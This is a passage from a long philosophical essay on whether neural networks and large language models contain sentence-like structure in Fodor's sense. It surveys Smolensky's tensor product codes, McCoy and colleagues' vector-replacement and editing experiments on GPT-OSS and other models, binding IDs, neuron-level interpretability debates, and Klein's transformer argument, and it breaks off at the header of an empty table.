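In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued that Smolensky had not escaped the dilemma. Tetzlaff, who sides with them, explains the argument carefully. In a language of thought, a complex symbol can't occur unless its constituents occur too, just as nobody can write "Andy loves Betty" without writing "Andy". But a tensor product code can occur without its constituents. A network could enter the state (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2) even if no group of its units had ever held the vector for cats. On this view, we can calculate that vector from the state, but it isn't in the state, so it can't cause anything and therefore can't explain what the network does next.

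The worked example makes this objection look fairly strong. Neither 1 nor 2 appears among the four numbers. The same numbers are also the sum of other fillers in other roles, and nothing in the list favours one decomposition over the other. With roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, the fillers would be (−1.8, 0.4) and (2.6, 2.2), which are not the codes for any words in the example.

A network can even swap the sentence's subject and object without first finding them. Multiply the code for "cats chase dogs" on the right by the matrix with rows (−0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96), and the result is (1, 3) and (−1, 2), the code for "dogs chase cats". The same matrix works whichever nouns fill the two roles. The swap takes one step, and no unit or group of units ever holds cats or dogs alone. Tetzlaff describes this as processing the whole vector at once, and contrasts it with a Classical process,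 which would pick out the two names and exchange them.

Smolensky replied with an analogy to sound. When a pianist plays a chord, the air carries one complicated wave, and no stretch of it belongs to a single note. Each note still has its own effects, since a listener can pick it out. The constituents of a sentence could be present in a vector in the same way, superimposed on each other but each still having its own effects.

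Tetzlaff thinks the analogy fails. Physical waves pass through each other unchanged, so each note's wave is in the air along with the others. The constituents of a vector are related to it only by arithmetic, and the network may never have produced them. He thinks a vector is more like a recording of a chord on magnetic tape. The pattern on the tape carries information about the notes, but it doesn't contain the patterns that recording each note separately would have produced. One could also give each type of chord its own arbitrary number, which would carry the same information and have no parts.

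The philosopher Robert Matthews offers another defence, based on Fodor's own view that a science is committed to whatever its explanations require. Matthews argues that if we can't explain how a tensor product network behaves without breaking its vectors into fillers and roles, we should accept that the fillers and roles exist and have effects. Tetzlaff answers that this assumes what is in dispute, because an explanation can rely on a decomposition without treating each piece as a cause.

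The objection seems weaker when the roles are the simplest ones. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the code for "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Its first column is cats and its second is dogs, side by side like words on a page. Smolensky treated such codes as special cases of the same method. The roles in the worked example are these two rotated by about 53 degrees, and a single multiplication rotates them back. If Fodor and McLaughlin are right, a network using the simple roles has real constituents and one using the rotated roles doesn't, though both could do all the same things with the same sentences.

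They could insist that the difference matters because units are physical, unlike angles of rotation, and in the first network particular units represent cats. This position is consistent, but it makes having a language of thought depend on a detail that doesn't affect what the system can represent or infer.

Editing the code is a better test of whether the constituents make a difference. If we subtract the matrix for cats-as-subject and add the one for dogs-as-subject, the code becomes (−0.6, 4.2) and (−0.2, 1.4), with all four numbers changed. Unbinding the subject now gives dogs, and unbinding the object still gives dogs, so the sentence is now "dogs chase dogs". The same subtraction and addition would replace cats with dogs as the subject of any sentence in this code. This wouldn't work if the sentences were numbered arbitrarily, like the chords. Changing sentence 4,071 into sentence 88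 might replace the subject, but subtracting the same amount from another sentence's number would make an unrelated change.

So Fodor and McLaughlin are right that these are not constituents in Fodor's sense, but they can still be causes. If changing a constituent reliably changes the matching part of what the network does, then the constituent is a cause in the ordinary sense. Establishing this for an actual network takes a causal intervention as well as the arithmetic, because later layers might not use the decomposition.

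According to Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, Fodor and McLaughlin also relied on a general principle of necessity. In their view, it is a psychological law that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so a theory must explain why this has to be so. A designer can build a tensor product network that handles both sentences, but could also build one that handles only the first. Hadley remarks that if this analysis is correct, hardly any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

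This argument may count equally against ordinary symbol-processing programs, since someone could write one with a rule that allows "John" as a subject but never as an object. Constituents make systematicity easy to get, whether they are symbols on a tape or vectors, but something else has to guarantee it, and in a trained network only the training could do that.

Neither side conceded. Smolensky answered with a 67-page paper, and McLaughlin (1997) gave what he called a partial reply to it in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. In the same year, Fodor published a sequel arguing that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

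### Three views of symbols in networks

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, distinguish three positions on how neural networks relate to symbol systems. They favour one that Smolensky first proposed in 1988.

Eliminativism is the view that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from our theories of thinking. Its best-known defenders are connectionists such as Rumelhart and McClelland. Eliminativists can accept that a symbolic description sometimes predicts what a network will do, but they think that it gives a rough summary of the behaviour and misdescribes the process behind it. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same word for a more extreme view, that psychology can do without representations altogether. They didn't accuse connectionists of holding that.)

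Implementationalism, which develops the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, predicts that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. If so, the details of the vectors matter little to the theory of thought, and replacing one constituent with another should work every time, apart from hardware faults.

Limitivism, which lies between eliminativism and implementationalism, holds that networks come closer and closer to symbol systems under ideal conditions but never exactly become them. Unlike eliminativists, limitivists think symbols are part of the correct account of how a network works, but they think this account is only approximately true, which implementationalists deny.

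The worked example can show what "approximately" might mean. Suppose the network also has to store the verb, with only two numbers for each role. Let "chase" be (2, −1) and the verb role be (1, 0). Three roles made of two numbers each can't all be independent, so unbinding the subject also picks up some of the verb. For "cats chase dogs", the result is now (1, 2) plus 0.6 times (2, −1), which is (2.2, 1.4). The nearest word to that is "dogs". The network still has fillers and roles, and they still determine what it does, but it misidentifies who is chasing.

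This happens less with longer vectors. A vector of several thousand numbers has room for a great many almost perpendicular roles, and the leaks between them can be too small to change which word is nearest. As the vectors get longer, the network behaves more and more like a perfect symbol system, which is one way to understand the "limit" in limitivism. McCoy and colleagues don't commit to this reading, and they list other candidates, including unlimited training, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise.

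Leaving the limit open makes limitivism harder to refute. An eliminativist also expects symbolic descriptions to be roughly right some of the time, so an edit that works in most cases isn't enough by itself to show which view is right. The pattern of failures is more informative. If a network binds fillers to roles in a crowded space, its mistakes should become more common as a sentence fills more roles, and they should tend to confuse constituents whose roles are close together. If the symbols are only a summary, we have no particular reason to expect the mistakes to depend on the roles.

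The departures from exact symbols may also be useful. Unlike a sentence on a tape, a vector can hold a blend of words. In the example, a subject that is 70% cats and 30% dogs is (1.6, 1.7). A system with blends could hold several readings of an ambiguous phrase at once, or give more weight to a typical subject than to an odd one, while still recording who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this mixture of rule-like and statistical processing may be part of why language models handle language so well.

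In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues (2025) also expect the truth to lie somewhere between elimination and implementation. But in their view, symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that a mind or a network has to solve, not necessarily the processes that solve them. Modern networks show much of the flexibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn took as evidence for inner symbols, so that flexibility is now weaker evidence that people have them.

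## Do trained language models build sentence-like structure?

If a model's activation vectors are sums of fillers multiplied by roles, researchers should be able to calculate them with a formula, replace the model's own vectors with the calculated ones, and get the same answers. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported doing this, first with small networks that rearrange lists of letters and then with large language models. Their experiments are probably the most direct test so far of whether trained networks contain sentence-like structure.

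Their procedure, DISCOVER, starts from a guess about the roles. In the list Q M Z, the fillers are the three letters, and the roles might be first, second and third. The experimenters then train a very simple second model, which has one vector for each letter and one for each role and combines them by Smolensky's method. Training adjusts the numbers in this model until the vectors it produces are as close as possible to those in the network under study. The experimenters then feed the second model's vectors into the part of the network that produces the answer, and count how often the whole answer is still correct.

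The procedure can fail, so its successes are informative. Ten networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends (Q in Q M Z C is first from the left and fourth from the right), the formula gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time for every network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well. Counting only from the left worked badly, even though it also fully specifies the list. Using each letter's neighbours as its role worked less well than counting from both ends, even though it allowed 729 roles rather than 21, so having more numbers to adjust isn't enough to make a formula succeed.

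Another formula gave every letter the same role, which ignores the order of the letters. As expected, it failed for networks that had learned to reverse letters, but it did reasonably well for networks that had learned to alphabetize them, a task in which the original order makes no difference. These small networks seem to record order mainly when the task requires it.

### Seven models and a full stop

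A large language model holds one vector per token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate network, the decoder, to reproduce the preceding sentence word for word from the full stop's vector.

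With sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, for every model and layer tested. It was still always right when given vectors calculated from the roles of subject, verb and object. These sentences all have the same structure, though, so "subject" and "second word" always refer to the same word.

More varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", distinguish between the two. McCoy and colleagues compared a formula based on word order, again counted from both ends, with one based on grammatical position, such as "adjective attached to the subject of the main verb". The word-order formula fitted the full stops much better. They suspected that training the decoder to write the words in order might have favoured this result, so they trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical tree instead,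 but the word-order formula still did better.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to find Mentalese at the end of a sentence. A record of word order has fillers and roles, but it describes an English sentence. A sentence in Mentalese should represent the spy as the helper whether the English was "The spy helped the poet" or "The poet was helped by the spy", but a code for word order puts the spy in a different position each time.

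In the same experiment, the decoder reproduced the whole sentence 71% of the time from the model's own vectors for the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% of the time from vectors calculated from the formula. This was surprising because the decoder had trained only on the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors follow the formula with some noise, and that the decoder learned to rely on the formula, so it does better without the noise. They take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without quite becoming them.

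Their explanation is plausible, but the formula starts from the correct words in the correct positions, so it can restore information that the model's own vector has lost. The 96% shows that the decoder can read an ideal code of this kind. The 71% is a better measure of how much of that code the model actually holds.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A decoder can read information that the model itself never uses, so McCoy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b read its own internal information instead. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic (for example, 7 + −6 × 3 = −11), syllogisms, working out what a few lines of Python code would return, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into yes/no questions. The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and over 96% on the other tasks.

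They then replaced its vectors at all 25 layers for every token except the fixed instructions and worked examples at the start, which the problem couldn't affect. The model wrote its answers from the calculated vectors, and its accuracy hardly changed. The largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

The formula that achieved this is more complicated than the one for the full stops. It assumes that each vector encodes its own token and all the tokens before it, and each role depends on two positions, the token's and the vector's. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the word "tall" describes the poet and has little to do with the spy, so the formula gives it one role in the vector at "poet" and another in the vector at "spy". Formulas in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse. This matters because a model that kept every word in a separate vector would have no binding problem to solve.

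The winning formula also uses many roles, with 1,130 for the passives and 3,771 for the code. More roles mean more numbers to fit, and in five of the six tasks the winning formula had more roles than the word-order formula. But in the syllogisms it won with fewer, 1,772 against 1,956. The word-order formula came close behind in the three language tasks, so these results alone don't establish that the model uses grammar.

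### Moving an adjective

Replacing a whole vector tests the whole formula. To find out whether the formula's parts have separate effects, McCoy and colleagues edited one part at a time. They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 trials of each, and the model responded as predicted in 90.3% of trials on average. One kind of edit changed a number in an arithmetic problem. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14, but if the edit changes the 3 to an 8, it should answer −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time.

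Moving a word is a harder test than replacing one, because it changes the role and keeps the filler. Suppose the model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The experimenters leave the text alone and change the vectors:

new vector = old vector − (polite as object's adjective) + (polite as subject's adjective)

They use the formula to calculate both terms in brackets, and make the change at every layer and every token position whose code should include the adjective. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase, such as "near the clever gardener", worked 89.2% of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb inside the clause had to change from singular to plural.

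These edits might only be moving "polite" from one word position to another. To check, McCoy and colleagues found pairs of moves with the same start and end positions but different grammar. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth word to eighth. It moves the same way in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but there it starts out describing the object and ends up inside a phrase attached to the object. If only position mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence would work equally well on the other. In the tense task, for this pair, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other.

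The results for relative clauses were less clear. In the worst case, edits calculated for the wrong sentence still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with 98% and 100% for edits calculated for the right sentence. So GPT-OSS does represent grammatical position when it has to transform a sentence, but in some constructions it apparently mixes this with word order. The results for full stops may differ only because the experimenters looked in a different place. The model may store the words at the full stop and the grammar in the vectors of the words themselves.

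### Pairs the formula had never seen

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that a network could have one feature for Mary-as-subject and an unrelated one for Mary-as-object. The results so far don't rule this out, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can learn a separate code for every pair of word and role. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by showing that DISCOVER fitted an artificial network well even though they had given each pair an arbitrary vector.

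So they kept some pairs out of the formula's training. For example, the training data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, and the formula would then have to calculate the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject. If the model's codes for the two pairs were unrelated, training on one would not help with the other, and the formula could at best match words to places by elimination. A sentence with *n* unseen pairs would leave *n* words for *n* places, so the chance of matching them all correctly would be 1/*n*!, which is one in two for two pairs and one in 120 for five.

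The formula did far better than this for all seven models. It gave the right answer 90% of the time for Llama-3.1-8b in one set of trials with five unseen pairs. It failed completely on the artificial network with arbitrary codes, as it should if the test is valid.

These successes often depended on a penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions. Without it, Llama-3.1-8b scored zero. A formula fitted without the penalty apparently memorises pairs even when a more regular description fits. The GPT-OSS figures below come from the trials that McCoy and colleagues used to choose the penalty's strength. Each problem contained two unseen pairs, so ruling out the seen pairs and guessing would score 50%.

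| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Running code | 93% | 100% |
| Passives | 100% | 100% |
| Change of tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

Arithmetic is the exception, and McCoy and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the model doesn't need to be systematic there, because ten digits in three positions make only thirty pairs, and it could use a separate code for each. A separate code for every English noun in every grammatical position would take far more. Or the model may bind digits to roles that the experimenters didn't try.

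That last possibility points to a general limit of the method. The experimenters choose the roles, so when a formula succeeds, we learn only that those roles are sufficient, not that the model uses exactly those. For example, a formula that counted from both ends would also fit a model that counted only from the left. The sentences came from templates filled with words for occupations, and a short program could do any of the six tasks perfectly. The experiments leave out the idioms, vagueness and exceptions that are common in ordinary language. McCoy and colleagues also leave open how a network produces these vectors, since transformers don't normally contain a step that computes a tensor product. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

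Finally, the roles are mostly grammatical. The subject of an English sentence can be the one who helps or, in a passive sentence, the one who is helped. The experiments are strong evidence that a model breaks sentences into parts it can recombine, but weaker evidence about how it represents the situation a sentence describes.

### Tags that tie names to facts

Research on binding comes closer to that question. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), gave models short texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt found that the vectors for "Alice" and "France" carry matching tags, which they called binding IDs, and that "Bob" and "Thailand" carry a different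 matching pair. The tags are vectors that the model adds to its vectors for the words.

They tested this by swapping the tags on the two people, and the model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the tags on the countries as well, the model gave its original answers again. They found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA.

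Matching tags solve the binding problem for Alice and France, because only Alice could be the resident. For "Alice loves Bob", the model would also need something like a role, because either person could be the lover.

In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used the tags to build "propositional probes". These probes turn a model's vectors for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" into the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). One part of the probe detects names and occupations, and another identifies which of them the model has bound together. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They gave correct statements even when a planted instruction or a gender stereotype led the model to answer wrongly.

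The output looks a lot like Fodor's inner sentences, but part of the resemblance comes from the probe. The researchers supplied the predicate "WorksAs" themselves, reasoning that a person bound to an occupation presumably has that job. They found the binding between Greg and nurse in the model, but this doesn't show whether the model also has a separate part that means "works as".

Yang and colleagues studied processing as well as representation in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models to continue patterns of arbitrary words. After examples of the form "dax wug dax", for instance, a model should continue "fep lum" with "fep". They identified three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence. Heads in the early layers convert words into abstract variables, so that "dax wug dax" becomes A B A. Heads in the middle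 layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the word that the variable stands for in the current example. The middle step is close to what Fodor meant by computation over syntax, because it depends on the pattern, not on which words fill it.

Models bind related items less cleanly as texts get longer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2026) studied models that had to keep track of many pairs, such as who loves which food. With a few pairs, the models find the answer by its position in the list. With more pairs, position becomes unreliable for those in the middle, and the models also use other methods, such as looking up a person by the food they love. Losing track of the middle of a list is expected of a network that packs many positions into a limited space, but not of a system of exact symbols.

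Gröndahl and colleagues (2023) concluded that transformers don't bind values to inner variables. They trained two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on rules that involved one set of words and tested them on another set. The models could copy or reverse strings of the new words, but they failed completely when they had to sort strings into classes by a comparable rule. In copying and reversing, the input is still available, and the model can use it as a kind of external memory.

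BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and a model's failure to learn a rule from a particular training set doesn't show that it has no variables. The argument about external memory is stronger. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can retrieve information from any of them, so it may not need to hold a complete inner sentence in one place. The last step Yang and colleagues describe is a lookup of this kind.

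One of McCoy and colleagues' results helps show how far this explanation goes. They repeated their edits on GPT-OSS but changed only the vectors at the edited word's position. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well as before, which suggests that a word's identity is stored mostly at its own position. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well, so the model also stores information about structure in the vectors of other words, which goes beyond copying the input.

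### Are there discrete parts at all?

The parts in these experiments are added together, and separating them takes a formula or a probe. A network might also have natural divisions. The obvious candidates are its neurons, thousands of which make up the step after attention in each layer. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the activation vector, multiplied by how active it is. If each neuron had one meaning, the vector would be built from discrete constituents in a rather literal sense.

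Until recently, most researchers thought it was hopeless to look for neurons that each match one clean feature in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated features. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to re-describe a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

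In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to produce some of that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. For example, a neuron in a language model responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

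In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing this with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project interpreted in 2023, because the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined that model and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase for the same network, although the tools and perhaps the standard had changed too.

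Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this standard. He thinks Cammarata counts a neuron as having a single meaning too easily. The objection is especially relevant to the language of thought. A chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense as a history of the neuron, but it doesn't give the neuron one content that it contributes on every occasion. Words in natural languages pick up new senses in much the same way, as "head" did in "head of state". Mentalese is supposed to be free of that sort of ambiguity, because people use it to tell the senses apart.

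In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic avoid part of this difficulty by studying both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The contribution also keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to a different layer. A neuron can therefore have many triggers and still make a consistent contribution.

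Their main example also shows that such a neuron can be very different from a concept. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two share only a name. The neuron is a discrete part with a stable effect, but that effect is on a word, so it would be odd to call the neuron the model's idea of John.

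Other work from 2026 supports the view that neurons are reasonable units to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. However, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still starts from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

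Neurons are unlikely to be the words of an inner sentence, because each token needs too many of them. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons they tested in each layer, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. That is sparse for a network, but it is still hundreds of neurons per layer for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. If neurons are constituents at all, they must be much finer-grained than concepts like CATS or CHASE.

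Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, that would not solve the binding problem, since the same neurons could be active whether the cats chased the dogs or the dogs chased the cats. Nanda also worries that understanding what each neuron does may not be enough to understand what a group of them does together. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active, which could not happen in a compositional system.

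## Do models reason by means of that structure?

Fodor's theory requires a model to use the parts of its stored sentences to draw conclusions, but a model could store sentences in well-formed parts without using them this way. The usual example of an inference that depends on form is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Someone who believes that the shop is shut, and that if the shop is shut then its lights are off, can conclude that its lights are off. The rule works equally well for "the blicket is dax" and "if the blicket is dax then the fep is lum", although the made-up words mean nothing.

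Association can lead to the same conclusion about the shop. Someone who has walked past many shut shops may think of dark windows on hearing that a shop is shut, without using the "if" sentence. Association would give this person no conclusion about the fep, and it might give them the wrong one if the premise were that this shop leaves its lights on when it is shut. Unfamiliar and unexpected premises are therefore the most useful for telling the two kinds of step apart.

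Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, two of the philosophers who proposed the six properties, described the form-driven kind of step in 2018 and called it a "bare inferential transition". *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains that such a step must meet three conditions. The thoughts before and after it must both have a sentence-like format. The mind's architecture must contain a rule that fits the two thoughts because of how their parts are arranged. Nothing else may intervene to bring about the step. The rule may mention logical words such as "if", but not things such as shops or lights, and the thinker needn't be aware of it.

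A mind with inner sentences could fail this test if it moved from one sentence to the next by association, because the grammar of the sentences would then make no difference to what it thought next. A mind could also pass the test and still make many mistakes. Distraction or a lack of memory might keep it from following its rule most of the time, or the rule itself might be bad. "If P then Q, and Q, so P" is a fallacy, but a mind that applied it to every subject would still be inferring by form. So whether a language model's answers are right or wrong is not enough to show whether it infers or only associates.

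### If models think, do they only associate?

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models don't think, because thinkers mostly infer correctly and models would not. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, so a thoroughly irrational model would be a thinker. But they suspect that models don't infer at all. They conclude that if models think, they probably think only by association, as when PARIS brings FRANCE to mind.

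Associative thinking would still be thinking in an ordinary sense, since people say that one thing "made me think of" another, but it would be a limited kind. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that associating lawyers with being unscrupulous is different from judging that they are unscrupulous, because association doesn't apply a predicate to a subject. Associative thinking would also be neither rational nor irrational.

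Their argument depends on what can change a mental step. Suppose you ate lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomited. The smell may now make you feel sick. Learning that someone had poisoned the fish won't help, but extinction or counterconditioning might. In extinction, you smell the fish repeatedly without getting sick until the link weakens. In counterconditioning, the link acquires the opposite emotional value, as when a dog stops leaving the yard because its collar gives it a shock. If only extinction and counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change a step, the step is probably associative.

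Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to four ways of changing a trained model:

- More training on text is extinction. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough of Wikipedia.
- Training on human ratings is counterconditioning. Low scores for "that's a stupid question" discourage the model from producing it.
- Changing the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random, doesn't target any particular step.
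- Chatting seems to give the model reasons, since a model may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas when someone points out that it isn't in Texas. But a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of chatting. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments with Alice and Bob showed that a model can hold a new fact in its activation vectors with no change to its weights. This state is temporary, but so is a person's belief that the kettle is on, and both can serve as premises. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a belief has to last. The model would then lack beliefs in their sense, but it might still respond to reasons.

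How a model learned a step is also a poor guide to what kind of step it is. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on short programs in which variables take their values from other variables. It relied on shallow shortcuts at first but ended up with a general procedure for tracing a value back to its source, whatever the variables were called. By the standards of *How LLMs Might Think*, this training was extinction or counterconditioning, yet it produced something that looks like a rule. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves grant that some learning within a conversation doesn't look very associative. For example, a model that reads 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 can work out 4 → 9 from the pattern.

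They also mention a more direct argument for their conclusion. Several researchers have argued that models have no sentence-like representations, and if that is right, models can't make form-driven inferences. One of these researchers' arguments starts from the mathematics of the transformer.

### Klein's bag of tiles

In *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein sorts formats by how much order they impose. Sublinear formats, such as sets, have no order. Linear formats, such as lists, put one item after another. Supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure because their items can stand in several relations at once. Klein assumes, like most of cognitive science since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, that human language needs supralinear formats, and he argues that transformers support linear ones at best.

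The argument begins with transformers in which every position can attend to every other, such as BERT. If you shuffle the input vectors, the output vectors are shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged:

T(PX) = P T(X)

Here X is the collection of input vectors, P reorders them and T is the transformer. Klein calls this permutation invariance and compares the vectors to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Without information about position, the network would treat "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" alike. Designers therefore add a code for each word's position to its vector, which is like writing a number on each tile. Klein holds that this gives the network information about order, but that its input is still an unordered collection.

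Chatbots instead use masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. This imposes an order, but it also prevents later words from changing earlier vectors. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The vector at "fish" must be the same in both sentences, although the word is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. Building a tree seems to require attaching later words to earlier ones, so Klein concludes that these models are restricted to lists.

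The equation is correct, but it concerns the order in which a computer stores the vectors, not the order of the words. If each vector encodes its word's position, shuffling the vectors doesn't change the sentence they represent. An unordered collection can also hold a lot of structure if its items carry the right labels. For example, Smolensky's tensor product code is a sum, which is the same in any order, yet it distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Klein looks for structure in the relations between vectors, but it could be inside each vector.

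Klein also holds that, without position codes, even a masked transformer is insensitive to the order of earlier tokens. This is true of one layer but not of two. In the first layer, the vector at "chase" in "cats chase dogs" can take in information from "cats" but not from "dogs". In "dogs chase cats", it can take in information from "dogs" instead. The second layer therefore receives a different vector for "chase" in each sentence, so its output at a final full stop can also differ.

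Newer models differ even more from Klein's examples, which come from OpenAI's first GPT. McCoy and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS never adds position codes to its vectors. Position affects only how its attention heads match tokens. Any information about position that researchers find in the vectors must have come from the model's own processing.

Klein's point about later words is stronger, because the vector at "fish" can't depend on the words after it. But the vector at "rod" could represent the whole sentence so far, with "fish" as a verb. Klein recognized this possibility and admitted that the argument is "not an entirely knockdown" one. But each position would have to carry the structure of everything before it, and Klein saw no obvious way for a transformer to do that.

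GPT-OSS seems to do roughly this, since its vectors encode the earlier words along with their roles, and those roles depend on grammar as well as word order. We would not expect this if the vectors encoded only a list of words. The edits by McCoy and colleagues also changed the results of calculations. When they swapped the roles of two numbers in an arithmetic problem, the model gave the answer to the new problem 97.8% of the time. When they moved a letter from one list to another in a piece of code, it gave the new output 95.0% of the time. In these tasks, at least, the model's output depends on how the parts are arranged.

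Klein could still reply that representing a structure is different from having it. A photograph of a graph carries the same information as the graph, but a program can't add an edge to the photograph. But Klein tests a format by which operations it supports and what they leave unchanged. GPT-OSS does fairly well on that test, since editing one role usually changes the matching part of the output and leaves the rest alone. However, the experimenters made these edits, and they didn't show the model making such changes itself as steps in a longer argument.

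Klein attached a note to the paper saying he was not entirely happy with the draft but stood by its general argument. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise a related journal paper in which Klein argues that models can represent complex structures, but in formats much simpler than ours.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

A form-driven reasoner also needs logical concepts such as AND and NOT, and experiments on learning provide some evidence about these. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that Piantadosi and colleagues gave people in 2016, in which the learner has to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from examples. At the time, the best models of how people do this were the Bayesian programs of the probabilistic language of thought.

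The language models were given the objects as text, for example "medium blue rectangle", in groups of one to five. They labelled each object in a group as wudsy or not, then received the correct labels before going on to the next of the 25 groups. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only operators such as AND, OR and NOT. The other 78 also needed quantifiers such as "all" and "some", because they compared objects within a group, as in "the only blue object".

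In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table gives the accuracy of two of the best models on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence. The figures for the Bayesian program come from the second experiment.

| Learner | Rules without quantifiers | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
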